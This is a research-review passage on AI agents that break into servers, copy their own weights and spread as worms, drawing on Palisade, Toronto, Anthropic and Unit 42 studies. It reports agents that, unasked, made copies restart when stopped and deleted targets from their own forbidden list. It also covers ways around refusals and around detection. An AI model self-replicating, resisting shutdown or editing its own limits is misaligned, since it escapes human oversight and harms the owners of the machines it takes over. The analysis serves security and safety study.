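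For the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model, the worst point was the handoff between the two agents. It gained control of a server 30 times but started the copying agent only 15 times. Qwen3.6-35B failed at the same point on 15 of the 25 servers it captured. Claude and GPT didn't have to make this handoff, which is another reason to be cautious when comparing the two groups. Some of these failures may come from the harness rather than the model, and a simple script that started the second agent might recover many of those runs.

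Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handoff to the agent running out of room for text or to a transfer that timed out, "rather than capability limits". These causes are hard to separate from capability, because keeping track of a long job and choosing a transfer that will finish are part of deploying a model, as the server benchmarks showed. Their explanation does suggest that success rates could rise without a better model, since the researchers used general-purpose coding harnesses and did not tune them for this task.

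The percentages are also rough because each model had so few runs. The 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6 and about 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4. The gap between those two models is real, but the order of the models in the middle of the table could easily change.

### What happens to the rates when refusals count

Of the 1,153 runs the researchers counted, 517 (45%) ended with the model refusing. Excluding these runs raises the success rates, in some cases by a lot.

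The researchers started the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model 124 times against the first application. It refused 77 times, and nine of the remaining 47 runs produced a working copy. The published rate of 19% leaves out the refusals, and including them lowers it to 7%. An attacker would therefore need about 14 launches for each copy, compared with about five if the model never refused.

| Model | Refused | Success rate without refusals | Success rate with refusals |
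|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 of 40 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 of 82 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 of 59 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 77 of 124 | 19% | 7% |

The higher rate better measures what a model can do and what a determined attacker could get from it. Refusals were inconsistent and varied with the wording of the task, so an attacker could try again. Someone with an open-weight model could also retrain it not to refuse. The lower rate is closer to what would happen if someone gave these instructions to an unmodified model once.

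Leaving out refusals also assumes that the refused runs would have gone about as well as the others, which may be wrong. The researchers used several wordings, and if a model accepted mainly those that also helped it do the job, the published rate would be too high for the wordings it refused.

Refusals matter more in a chain, because a copy that refuses to attack ends its branch. When copies of the 122-billion-parameter model attacked their second target, none of the 114 runs ended in a refusal, but at the third target 327 of 421 did. Air and colleagues attribute the refusals to the application's name, which appeared in the instructions, and they added the fourth application as an alternative. A worm whose copies stop because of a target's name would be unreliable, although its author could fix this before releasing it.

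### A chain across four machines

The researchers tested chains in two ways. In the first, they saved the exact state of a container in which an agent had installed a working copy, then used that state as the starting point for an experiment against another application. The copy attacked from a machine that an agent had set up, but the researchers chose a successful copy to continue from and their software restarted it.

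Copies of the 122-billion-parameter model still gained full control in 94% of runs against the second target and 96% of runs against the third, excluding refusals. They produced a working copy in 10 of 114 runs (9%) and 6 of 94 runs (6%), respectively. At the measured rates, all three stages would succeed in a row about once in 930 attempts if nobody picked out the good copies. In a variant where the copying agent itself launched the next attacker, the model produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs.

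The second test used no containers, saved states or restarts. The researchers rented four machines from three cloud companies. They started Qwen3.6-27B once, on the first machine, and nobody intervened after that.

| Machine | Graphics card | Weakness planted there |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | A100 | None (starting point) |
| United States | A100 | Forged login |
| Finland | A100 | Template injection |
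| India | H100 | SQL injection |

At each step, the agent found the flaw, took control of the machine, copied its own weights and harness there and started an inference server. It also copied its original instructions and launched a new agent to follow them. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per machine. The researchers stopped the chain after the third break-in, when the copy in India was running and could have attacked again.

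The strongest evidence in the experiment that the copies worked is that those in the United States and Finland each completed another break-in and installation, which is far more than answering a short request. The copy in India did not have to do this.

One chain isn't enough to establish a success rate. If Qwen3.6-27B succeeded a third of the time at each step, as it did against the first application, three successes in a row would happen about 4% of the time. The odds may have been better, because the 33% is an average over several wordings of the task and the chain used only one. The Decoder reports that crossing borders was no harder for the agent than moving between neighbouring machines. This is expected on the internet, but having machines in different countries would complicate a real shutdown, because no single country's police could seize all four.

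The researchers had also arranged the route by setting the same name on every machine to point to the next target, so the same instructions worked each time and no copy had to search for a target. All the machines ran Ubuntu and had the same two services open to the network. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), published a month later, notes that earlier studies of self-replication had not tested spread by break-in across a varied network. Palisade's chain did spread by breaking in, but its machines differed only in their vulnerabilities.

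### How far the target was from a real server

Air and colleagues describe most of the limits themselves. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding a server that is reachable, exploitable and equipped with a suitable card. Their experiment did not test this search, because the agent received the target's name. The chain resembles level A5 on Lbath and colleagues' scale but falls short of it, because an agent at that level chooses its own targets, and people chose every machine in this chain.

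Each application had one flaw and little else to investigate. All six Claude and GPT models gained full control in more than 90% of single attempts, whereas the best model on Luo and colleagues' servers reached 69% with three attempts at each server.

The agents also had a less obvious advantage, because every application stored a working username and password for the machine it ran on, in an administrator's page, a settings file or a database. Real web applications rarely do this, and an intruder who takes over one usually has limited access and must find another way to reach the operating system. The stolen account also already had administrator rights, so the agent didn't need a second flaw to escalate its privileges. Against the first application, agents obtained the login details in 366 runs and went on to gain full control in 356 of them.

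The servers also had no defences, not even a limit on repeated attempts. Observers disagree about how much difference defenders would have made. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, considers the attack a series of fairly standard intrusion steps. The outside experts in the article expect moving so much data through a monitored company network to look suspicious.

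Air and colleagues already answer part of this objection. Companies that run AI models move very large files all the time, and only such a company is likely to have the right cards. The agents also transferred the weights in different ways, so a defender couldn't watch for a single method. In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for open-weight models, although nobody had suggested it. This would look like an ordinary download. Copying took 30 to 60 minutes, while the researchers cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion.

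The comparison with 10 days is too favourable to the attacker. Many intruders try to avoid notice, but a language model needs most of a graphics card's memory for as long as it runs. The cards in the experiment were idle, whereas on a real server the owner's work may already fill their memory. The copy then won't start unless the agent stops that work, and the owner would probably notice that within hours.

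A model's size limits its ability to spread this way. Watkins argues that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself because it needs too much hardware. The same is true of the largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, which ran on 32 accelerators in Wu and colleagues' tests. Far more machines can run smaller models. Qwen3.6-27B runs on one card that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and Air and colleagues consider it small enough to run on the best consumer cards.

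Palisade instructed the agents to replicate, so its experiment provides no evidence on whether a model would do so unasked. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, described the result to Live Science as "more a worm with a planner attached". That description is fair, and such a worm would still be dangerous if a criminal released it. But the experiment shows only that an agent with explicit orders can break into a vulnerable, suitably equipped server and install a model that does the same to another server.

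### Newer models and cheaper machines

Newer models have superseded all those in the experiment. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that AISI was already testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by July 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra has since solved Zero Energy. Testing these models on Palisade's first application would show little about how well they can break into systems, since even Opus 4 took control of it every time. A harder target would be more informative, as would a test that required a newer open-weight model to copy itself.

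The closest successor, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic, 2026), examines whether models could spread without the expensive cards, using cheap, poorly secured devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters tried to get another model running on nine types of hardware and succeeded on eight. This is a notable result for such a small model because unfamiliar equipment was a serious weakness for the agents in InferenceBench, although those agents also had to make the server fast.

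The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 gives more of the figures in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). On an isolated network of eight machines, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 installed a model on all eight in four of five runs and on seven in the other. When agents passed their debugging notes to the next generation, the deployment success rate rose from 45% to as much as 84%. Palisade's copies received the original instructions, but a copy that also receives a record of what failed doesn't have to solve the same installation problem again.

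Like Claude in Palisade's experiment, GLM-5.2 did not copy itself, but installed a smaller model with 8 billion parameters. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* adds that the simplified tests left out some security steps, so they were easier than a full break-in and installation. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect models of that size to match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

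Cheap devices are also very slow. The researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 TV boxes costing $55 each, which together produced 0.39 tokens per second. If one break-in and installation took 100,000 tokens, an agent running at that speed would need about three days. Zhou and Freeman likewise expect the number of copies to take days to double. Palisade's chain added a machine in under an hour, but it needed a data-centre GPU at every step.

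## A self-spreading program on a 33-machine test network

Palisade's researchers chose the route of their chain in advance and gave each machine on it one easily exploited flaw. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, published on June 2, 2026, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow, describes a test on a more varied network, where the agent had to find its own targets. The worm, driven by an open-weight model, took full control of about 23 of 33 machines in a week without human direction. Every machine had a planted weakness, and nobody was defending the network.

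### Fixed exploits and generated attacks

In 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted critical services in 150 countries through a single flaw in Windows. It carried a ready-made exploit for that flaw, so a patch was enough to stop it. The Morris worm of 1988 used a memory error, a debugging feature in a mail program and weak passwords, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026). But even a worm with several preprogrammed methods can try only what its author foresaw.

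The worm built by Guan and colleagues works out an attack for each machine. It examines the target, forms a hypothesis about the weakness, writes or adapts an attack, and uses the result to decide what to do next. This is most useful against bad settings and faults in a company's own web applications, which differ from one machine to another and have no standard exploit. Patching a single flaw doesn't stop a worm like this, but this one used no zero-days, so patching and correcting settings across the whole network would have stopped it.

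The language-model worm is slower and less reliable than a worm with a fixed exploit because it has to work out each attack. WannaCry could have infected only one machine on the test network, the one with the Windows flaw it used, but it already had a working exploit for that flaw. The language-model worm could attack all 33 machines, but it took over the one with the WannaCry flaw in only 8 of 30 attempts. It needed about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. Slammer, which used a fixed exploit, infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes.

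Guan and colleagues don't report a comparison with a fixed worm carrying ready-made exploits for the same flaws, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the agent's adaptability added. The best indirect evidence that it helped is that, averaged across machines, the agent gained full control in 48% of attempts on bad settings and general programming mistakes, and in 43% of attempts on flaws in the CVE catalogue. Public exploits often existed for the catalogued flaws, but the agent had to construct its own attacks for the others.

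### How the harness supported a small model

The worm used an open-weight model released in 2025, which Guan and colleagues do not name and did not train further. The model was quantized to fit on one graphics card with 80 GB of memory, so it was small compared with the leading models but still too large for most of the machines the worm attacked.

A simple harness that gave the agent one set of instructions and unrestricted use of its tools failed quickly. Command output filled the model's context, and the agent lost track of its goal. It also tried to escalate its privileges on machines it had not yet entered. The researchers therefore divided the attack into eight phases, from scanning the network to launching a copy, with separate instructions and tools for each. The harness checked that the agent had completed each phase before letting it start the next.

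Within a phase, the harness made several requests to the model for each action, such as one to produce a plan and another to compare the plan with what had already failed. If the agent made no progress, the harness forced it to try another explanation or another machine. The harness also stored passwords and other findings outside the model's context so they would still be available dozens of steps later.

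Other studies also suggest that small models are sensitive to their harness. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 43.1 on command-line tasks with one harness and 25.0 with another. Happe and Cito cite earlier work in which extra structure helped smaller models attack networks of several machines, but they found that stronger models needed less of it. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model completed the same software task with every harness tested, but the most expensive harness cost 139 times as much as the cheapest.

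Guan and colleagues go further and argue that the design of the harness, rather than the ability of the model, limits such attacks. Their results only partly support this. The harness made the worm possible, but they attribute most failed break-ins to the model's limited ability to write working code. A better model in the same harness would probably have taken over more machines.

The harness also let the worm spread to machines that could not run the model. A copy on a printer or an ordinary office server could send its requests to a captured machine with a suitable graphics card. If that machine became overloaded or went offline, the design let requests go to another. Copies also shared the passwords they found and reserved targets so that no two copies would attack the same machine.

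### The network and the runs

The test network, FakeCorp, had 33 virtual machines that imitated Linux servers and workstations, Windows servers, and connected devices such as a printer and a camera. On 22 of them, the planted route to full control had two parts, usually one weakness that gave a foothold and another that allowed privilege escalation. The planted way into five machines was a password stored on another machine, which the agent had to compromise first. For at least two machines, the researchers supplied a basic login.

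Guan and colleagues ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each time. Every run began with one agent on one machine inside the network. The agent did not know the layout, the operating systems or the planted flaws, and nobody helped it after the start. The researchers counted a machine as compromised only if the agent gained full control, although a worm can often copy itself with less access. Because the worm could alter its own code and records, they also inspected every machine independently afterwards.

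| Result after seven days | Average per run | Share of 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness identified | 31.3 | 95% |
| Full control gained | 23.1 | 70% |
| Copy launched | 20.4 | 62% |

The worm took control of 70% of the network, but press reports give a slightly higher figure. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* reports that it exploited 73.8% of the network, and Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff* (2026) puts it at nearly three-quarters. The 73.8% appears to be 23.1 divided by 31.3, the share of machines the worm controlled among those where it had identified the weakness. A set-up error made one machine impossible to exploit in 10 of the 15 runs, and allowing for this raises the share of the whole network to about 71%.

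### From finding a flaw to launching a copy

The averages describe what the worm achieved after trying many machines repeatedly. A single attempt was much less likely to succeed.

| Stage | Attempts reaching it | Share of previous stage | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a machine | 954 | – | 100% |
| Correct weakness identified | 785 | 82% | 82% |
| Full control gained | 346 | 44% | 36% |
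| Copy launched | 306 | 88% | 32% |

By Guan and colleagues' counts, the 44% success rate covers only attempts in which the agent had already identified the weakness, though they describe it as covering all attempts. Of all attempts, 36% ended in full control and 32% in a working copy.

In about two-thirds of the failed break-ins, the agent identified the right weakness and chose a suitable technique but made a mistake in the attack, such as using the wrong punctuation, setting a tool incorrectly or failing to use the result of one step in the next. In another quarter, it knew the type of flaw but could not find the part of the application that contained it.

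Small models had the same difficulty in a more controlled test. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, gave twelve configurations of Qwen models a description of a known flaw and asked for an input that would crash the program. The models had 4 to 35 billion parameters and ran on a single GPU. In almost every run the researchers examined, including the failed ones, the model named the vulnerable function and stated the correct hypothesis. The difference between success and failure was whether the model turned that hypothesis into a working input. Even the smallest model solved most of the six easier tasks, but the harder ones required a model with 27 billion parameters. All the models used the same harness, which is further evidence that a harness can't make up for everything a small model lacks.

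The worm's success also varied with the kind of attack. The percentages below weight each machine equally so that the difficult machines, which the agent attacked more often, don't dominate the results.

| Kind of attack | Weakness identified | Full control once identified | Full control overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege escalation on Linux | 94% | 72% | 68% |
| Flaws in network services | 87% | 63% | 55% |
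| Flaws in web applications | 74% | 49% | 39% |
| Stolen or reused passwords | 81% | 34% | 28% |
| Privilege escalation on Windows | 77% | 34% | 25% |

Guan and colleagues think the model was more familiar with Linux because practice challenges and public tests use it heavily. On web applications, the agent often wasted steps trying to use pages it had made up. Attacks with passwords depended on whether a copy had already found the right password on another machine.

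The 88% success rate for launching a copy depended heavily on tools the researchers built. During development, the agent kept making mistakes when it tried to set up its own software on unfamiliar machines, so the researchers gave it tools that packaged the worm, installed what it needed and started the copy. The model still had to deal with problems the tools did not handle, such as missing permissions or incompatible software. An agent that had to write every installation step itself would probably do worse.

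### Why fragile attempts add up

A worm can attack a machine again after a failure, and each new copy can try a different approach. Suppose every attempt on every machine had the same 36% chance of gaining full control, and each attempt's outcome was independent of the others. The chance of taking a given machine would then rise with the number of tries:

| Attempts on one machine | Chance of at least one success |
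|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 1 − 0.64² = 59% |
| 3 | 1 − 0.64³ = 74% |
| 5 | 1 − 0.64⁵ = 89% |

The worm made an average of 1.9 attempts per machine in each run. Some machines received more attempts than others because the worm stopped attacking a machine once it had control and could direct later attempts at the rest.

The calculation explains why a worm that usually fails can still take over most of a network, but its assumptions are too simple. Some machines were far harder to take over than others. The agent took over one Linux server on all 15 attempts, but it took over another, which had a 2017 flaw in a widely used web framework, only once in 54 attempts. At that rate, an attacker would need about 37 independent attempts for a 50% chance of taking it over.

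Six machines were especially resistant, five with flaws in web applications and one running Windows. The worm attacked them 310 times over the 15 runs, or about 3.4 times per machine in each run. If each attempt had a 36% chance of success, the worm would have taken over a machine in roughly three-quarters of the 90 possible cases. It did so in 19, or 21%. Repeated attempts therefore let the worm take over the easier machines quickly but helped much less against the difficult ones.

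The same limit appears outside security. On one set of command-line tasks in *Blind Spots*, the small models left many more tasks unsolved than the larger GLM-5.2 did, even with up to 32 attempts.

Copies could also make later attempts easier by sharing what they found. In one run, the researchers accidentally included a file of administrator passwords with the worm's code. The agent found the file and shared the passwords with the other copies, and the worm spread rapidly. After 80 hours, the researchers tried to stop every copy but missed one, which still had the passwords and started a second wave. They excluded this run from the results. It is only one case, but it shows why removing nearly all copies of a worm may not be enough, especially if the stolen passwords still work.

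### Weaknesses newer than the model

A model has no information about flaws disclosed after its training ended unless someone provides it. Guan and colleagues tested whether this gap would protect a network by setting up three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026. One machine ran a notebook program, used to write and run code, with a flaw that let anyone who could reach it run commands. The other two had Linux kernel flaws that allowed privilege escalation.

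The agent gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). It succeeded in 13 of 27 attempts on the machine with the notebook program and 28 of 40 on the other two. The harness could search a collection of documents on known vulnerabilities, and for the Linux flaws a single document with public instructions was enough. These n-day attacks therefore tested whether the agent could apply new information rather than discover a flaw.

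The 61% rate is well above the 36% for the whole network, but it doesn't show that new flaws are easier for agents in general, because the sample is only three machines and one of the Linux flaws has an unusually reliable attack that works almost every time. The result does show that an attacker could update such a worm by adding a document, without retraining the model or redesigning the harness, so owners can't count on a model being too old to know about new flaws.

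Human attackers already exploit new flaws quickly, however. The security company Sysdig, whose report Guan and colleagues cite, reported that someone exploited the notebook flaw on real systems within 10 hours of its disclosure. A worm that can use new flaws adds to a danger that owners of vulnerable machines already face.

### Where the model ran

Guan and colleagues describe a worm that runs on stolen computing power, so each new infection costs the attacker nothing. The main runs did not test this, because the researchers did not have enough graphics cards to give each of the 15 networks its own. Instead, all the copies used a shared pool of 30 model servers outside the test networks. An average of 20.4 machines per run therefore received a copy of the harness but not of the model.

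A separate test covered the missing step on the five machines designated to have graphics cards. The researchers gave the agent full control of the machine and asked it to install the model, start an inference server and launch a copy that used it. The agent succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%), compared with 30 of 32 when the copy relied on a model elsewhere. Most of the difference came from getting the model server running, which was also the harder half of Air and colleagues' experiment.

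In the main runs, the agent gained full control in 56 of 108 attempts (52%) on the five machines with designated cards. If installation worked as well after a break-in as it did in the separate test, roughly 36% of attempts would end with the model running on the captured machine. At that rate, repeated attempts would often succeed. But no published run had the worm break into a machine, install the model there and then use that model to attack the rest of FakeCorp.

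The shared pool also makes the speed of the spread hard to interpret. Each run could make about ten requests to the model at once, roughly what a few captured cards would allow. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a worm starting with one card would have been slower at first. But capturing a card added no computing power in the main runs, whereas it would in a real attack. This may be one reason the number of infected machines at first grew by a steady amount each day instead of doubling repeatedly.

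Guan and colleagues say the worm has no single point of failure, because surviving copies could use another captured model server. In the main runs, each copy sent its requests back along the chain of infections to the first machine, which was connected to the pool. Shutting down that machine would have cut off every copy from the model. The design may avoid this weakness, but the main runs did not test that.

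### An undefended network

FakeCorp had no antivirus software, no active firewalls and nobody responding to alarms. Every machine could reach every other, and each target was guaranteed to have a flaw. Trevor Horwitz, chief information security officer at the security company TrustNet, told TechTarget that inconsistent settings, old systems and security tools make real networks harder for a worm to spread through than the network in a laboratory demonstration.

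Dividing a network into sections can slow a worm or make it die out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) illustrates this with invented figures for an attack that spreads between two classes of agents. Neither class could keep the attack going by itself, but because each could infect the other, the number of infections grew by about 9% per generation. Isolation and measures that stopped the attack from persisting reduced each generation to 38% of the size of the one before, so the spread would die out. Guan and colleagues expect that even basic separation between machines would have substantially limited their worm.

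The researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. It did not encrypt its messages, erase its traces or disguise its use of a victim's computing power, and it left consistent signs that monitoring software could detect. A criminal could add concealment, but the experiment did not test how well the model would manage it. The slow spread would also give defenders days to respond, although faster models and hardware would shorten that time.

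The agent took some steps that nobody had requested. In two runs, it set up a copy to restart if someone stopped it. It also changed its own code several times, in some cases removing a machine's address from its list of forbidden targets. The network's isolation did not depend on that list, because the researchers had placed the controls outside the virtual machines, where the agent could not alter them. They report that the agent never escaped the network.

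### What the researchers withheld

Guan and colleagues published the general design and the results, but not the code, the name of the model or many details of the harness. They consulted Canadian security authorities before publishing and are setting up a process for qualified researchers to request access for defensive work. They argue that criminals and governments are probably doing similar research, so keeping the findings secret would leave defenders unprepared. Mike Wilkes, chief information security officer at Aikido Security, also thinks attackers have probably begun to build such tools, though he told TechTarget that companies need not panic.

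Withholding these details makes the worm harder to copy, but it also makes the results harder to check, because outsiders can't repeat the runs or try a different model to see how much of the success came from the harness. They also can't tell how far the unnamed model lags behind the open-weight models released since. The choice is still reasonable, because building the harness took expertise, while anyone can download a newer model.

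## One operator's automated campaign against more than 460 targets

Every machine on the Toronto researchers' test network had a planted weakness, but an agent that searches the internet may not find a vulnerable machine. On July 30, 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an agent that a lone attacker had used against real systems. The attacker, a Chinese speaker, ran a DeepSeek model in an open-source harness called Hermes Agent and sent it instructions through the messaging service Telegram. The agent chose software to attack, looked for machines running it and tried to break in, but produced no confirmed compromise. The attacker also used conventional scripts to take data from three organisations and run commands on 11 systems.

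### How the agent exposed the operation

The record is unusually complete because the agent made a mistake. In response to a Telegram message, it started a file server in the operator's home folder instead of in a separate folder. Anyone on the internet could then read the operator's target lists, attack scripts, keys for AI services, command history and logs of the agent's sessions. Andy Piazza, who leads threat research at Unit 42, says in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* that the researchers could read the instructions to the models and see the operator trying various attacks.

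Investigators usually see only the traffic that reached the victim. These logs also record the targets the agent considered and dropped, with its reasons.

The record has gaps, partly because the operator was careful in other ways. The operator emptied exploit folders after use and deleted a file listing an unknown number of machines attacked in bulk. Unit 42 also found signs that the operator had used OpenAI's Codex to develop exploits, but no chat logs to confirm it. In the main recovered session, the researchers found no instruction after the first one. This is good evidence that the agent worked alone, though later instructions could be missing from the record. The report's text dates the session to May 7, but the caption of a figure reproduced in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) gives May 5.

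Unit 42 places the operator in Zhuhai, China, and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, believes the person has no link to a state. The Hacker News notes in *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) that public profiles fit this location but do not establish who the operator is.

### From one product to another

The agent first attacked Langflow, a program for building AI workflows, through a publicly known flaw that can let an outsider run code. It downloaded a public exploit and used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to find 84 installations. A scan found one running a vulnerable version, but the exploit also required either automatic login for visitors or a public workflow whose identifier the attacker knew, and the target had neither.

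The agent's note mentions three installations with this problem, but Unit 42 counts only one vulnerable target. The agent estimated that the number it could exploit was "probably 0" and decided to look for a more widely used product.

It checked how many installations FOFA listed for ten families of products. It then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for exploits of flaws catalogued in 2026 and sorted them by stars, a rough measure of popularity. It chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks. The n8n exploit had 258 stars, and the flaw had the maximum severity score of 10.0. FOFA listed 647,017 n8n installations worldwide, 25,209 of them in China.

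This exploit combined two flaws. The first let an outsider read files on the server, and the second let the attacker escape a restricted environment and run commands. The agent compared the versions affected by each flaw, took a sample of the Chinese installations and began checking them, but most did not respond.

| Stage | Langflow | n8n |
|---|---|---|
| Installations found through FOFA | 84 | 25,209 in China |
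| Sampled | All 84 | About 100 |
| Scanned or probed for a vulnerable version | 84 | About 40 |
| Judged vulnerable by version | 1 | 3 |
| Met the exploit's other conditions | 0 | 0 |
| Compromised | 0 | 0 |

One of the three n8n installations had three web forms the agent could reach, but all required a login. The agent reread the exploit and determined that it needed a form open to everyone. It then scanned more than 50 other Chinese installations in parallel and found no such form, and the recovered session ends there.

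Even the count of three may be too high. Unit 42 gives the versions as 1.18.0, 1.108.2 and 1.117.3, but the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in n8n Platform* says the first flaw affects only versions from 1.65.0 up to but not including 1.121.0. Unless 1.18.0 is a misprint, that installation was too old to have the flaw. The agent's reasoning, as quoted by Unit 42, mentions only the versions that fixed the flaws, so the agent may not have checked which version introduced the first flaw.

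### Fast selection, poor choices

Unit 42 was most impressed by the target selection. It says the agent did "hundreds of hours" of manual analysis in minutes. That figure looks high, and Unit 42 doesn't show how it reached it. A person who spent half an hour on each of the roughly 200 installations in the session would need 100 hours, and a competent attacker would use a script to check versions. FOFA had also found the machines, the slowest part of the work, before the agent started. The operator had given the agent a script for searching FOFA and a written procedure for using it.

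The agent's more useful achievement was linking several tasks after a single instruction. It scanned the Langflow installations, rated the product a poor prospect, compared ten alternatives and obtained an exploit for one of them. It also identified both failures and did not falsely report a break-in, a mistake that agents in professional tests made repeatedly.

The agent worked fast, but its judgement was much weaker. The Langflow attack had just failed because the exploit depended on how the owner had set up the program. The agent then chose another exploit that also depended on the owner's set-up. An experienced attacker would have read the conditions first, but the agent recognised the crucial one only after it had selected the product and found machines to attack.

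*The Ni8mare Test* (King, 2026), published four months earlier, had explained why the n8n flaw was a poor choice. King reported that the security company Horizon3.ai had found no customer with an exploitable n8n installation, even among those running vulnerable versions. An attacker needed an open form and a way to retrieve the file that the flaw exposed. A chatbot with access to the server's files could provide a way to retrieve it, but when King searched the internet, only 76 of about 70,000 installations had n8n's chatbot component. The severity score reflects how much damage an attack could do and, in general terms, how hard it is. It doesn't measure how many real installations meet the conditions, and GitHub stars don't either. The agent took the stars as a sign that attackers were using the exploit widely, but they may only show that many people found it interesting.

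### What the operator achieved without the agent

The operator's own attacks were more successful. Unit 42 lists seven attack routes, but one was non-working code that the operator apparently never ran. The other six were as follows.

| Software | Who attacked | Type of weakness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Agent | Code injection | Failed, required settings absent |
| n8n | Agent | File access, then escape from a restricted environment | Failed, no open form |
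| Citrix NetScaler | Operator | Leak of the device's memory | Data taken from three organisations |
| Marimo | Operator | Command access without a login | Commands run on 11 systems |
| Apache Tomcat | Operator | Unsafe handling of incoming data | Nine servers attacked, no confirmed success |
| Windows VPN service | Operator | Flaw in the connection software | Three systems attacked, no confirmed success |

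NetScaler is a device that companies place between the internet and their internal applications. The operator searched the leaked memory for tokens that keep users logged in, presumably to take over their sessions. The operator attacked one target, a Malaysian government body, over several days and later returned through a proxy to hide the source. The agent, by contrast, abandoned a product as soon as it looked unpromising. That is sensible for an attacker who will accept any victim, but it won't work against a particular organisation that is hard to enter.

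Marimo is a program for writing and running code in a browser. Its flaw had a severity score of 9.8, almost the same as n8n's, but Sysdig says attackers could exploit it with a single connection and no credentials. This probably explains much of why the operator compromised 11 systems and the agent none. The flaw became public on April 8, about a month before the recorded session, so the agent could have tried it too. It might have succeeded with an easier flaw, as agents often did in the test on 300 servers. The results suggest that the operator was better at choosing an attack, but they don't establish that the operator was better at carrying one out, because the attacks and the machines were different.

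The operator may also have had AI help with the attacks that Unit 42 calls manual. The operator maintains a tool that collects newly disclosed flaws from 17 sources and uses DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones. Unit 42 also notes that the folders where the operator had given Codex broad permissions matched the successful campaigns. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) says the operator did not use Codex for attacks, but this cannot be confirmed without the missing logs. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably led the operator to use DeepSeek for the autonomous work.

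Unit 42's report now lists 11 Marimo systems and three other confirmed successes, for a total of 14 among more than 460 targets, or about 3%. The true number could be higher because nobody knows what happened to the machines on the deleted list. The 460 targets include the operator's as well as the agent's, so the figure doesn't show how many machines the agent tried and failed to enter. Press accounts often give the total number of victims as three. The report originally gave three as the total number of confirmed successes even though it also listed the 11 Marimo systems, a contradiction that The Hacker News noticed.

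### How close the agent came

Unit 42 concludes that autonomous attacks are "operationally viable" and that the agent failed narrowly, because targets with weaker default settings would have been vulnerable to it. This is plausible for Langflow. According to BeyondMachines' *Critical Langflow RCE Vulnerability CVE-2026-33017 Exploited Within Hours*, automatic login is on by default, so the owner of the vulnerable installation had probably turned it off. Other attackers had already exploited the flaw on real machines. Sysdig recorded attacks in the first 48 hours after its disclosure, and The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026) reports that on March 25 the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed it as known to be exploited. By May, the agent was looking for machines whose owners had neither updated nor secured them, and other attackers may have found those machines first.

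The attack on n8n failed by a wider margin. King found that a default installation doesn't meet the exploit's conditions, so the agent needed a target whose owner had built a particular kind of workflow and left it open. UT Austin RSOC, a university security centre, credits "ordinary configuration hygiene" with stopping the agent. This fits the forms that required a login, but many other installations were probably safe because nobody had built the workflow the attack needed. The agent also sampled only about 0.4% of the Chinese installations, so it could easily have missed one that was open.

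Unit 42's description of the system as an "end-to-end" capability is harder to accept because the agent never gained a foothold, so the session included no privilege escalation, lateral movement or data theft. However, the agent chose its own targets, unlike the agents in Palisade's chain, and nobody had planted weaknesses for it to find. The session is therefore better evidence than most laboratory tests of independence in the early stages of an attack, but it provides no evidence about the later stages.

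### What one exposed server can't show

The detailed log covers one session by one operator using one model and one harness. It can't establish how often such an agent would succeed, even against the same software. Starting with a different flaw might have changed the outcome.

The way Unit 42 found the case makes it even less representative. An operator who had confined the agent to a separate folder, or had started the file server personally, might have left nothing for the researchers to read. Clumsy operators are therefore the most likely to appear in such reports. This operator took some precautions, but the agent undid them. A more careful attacker's successes might be recorded as ordinary break-ins, because a victim can't easily tell whether a person or an agent typed the commands.

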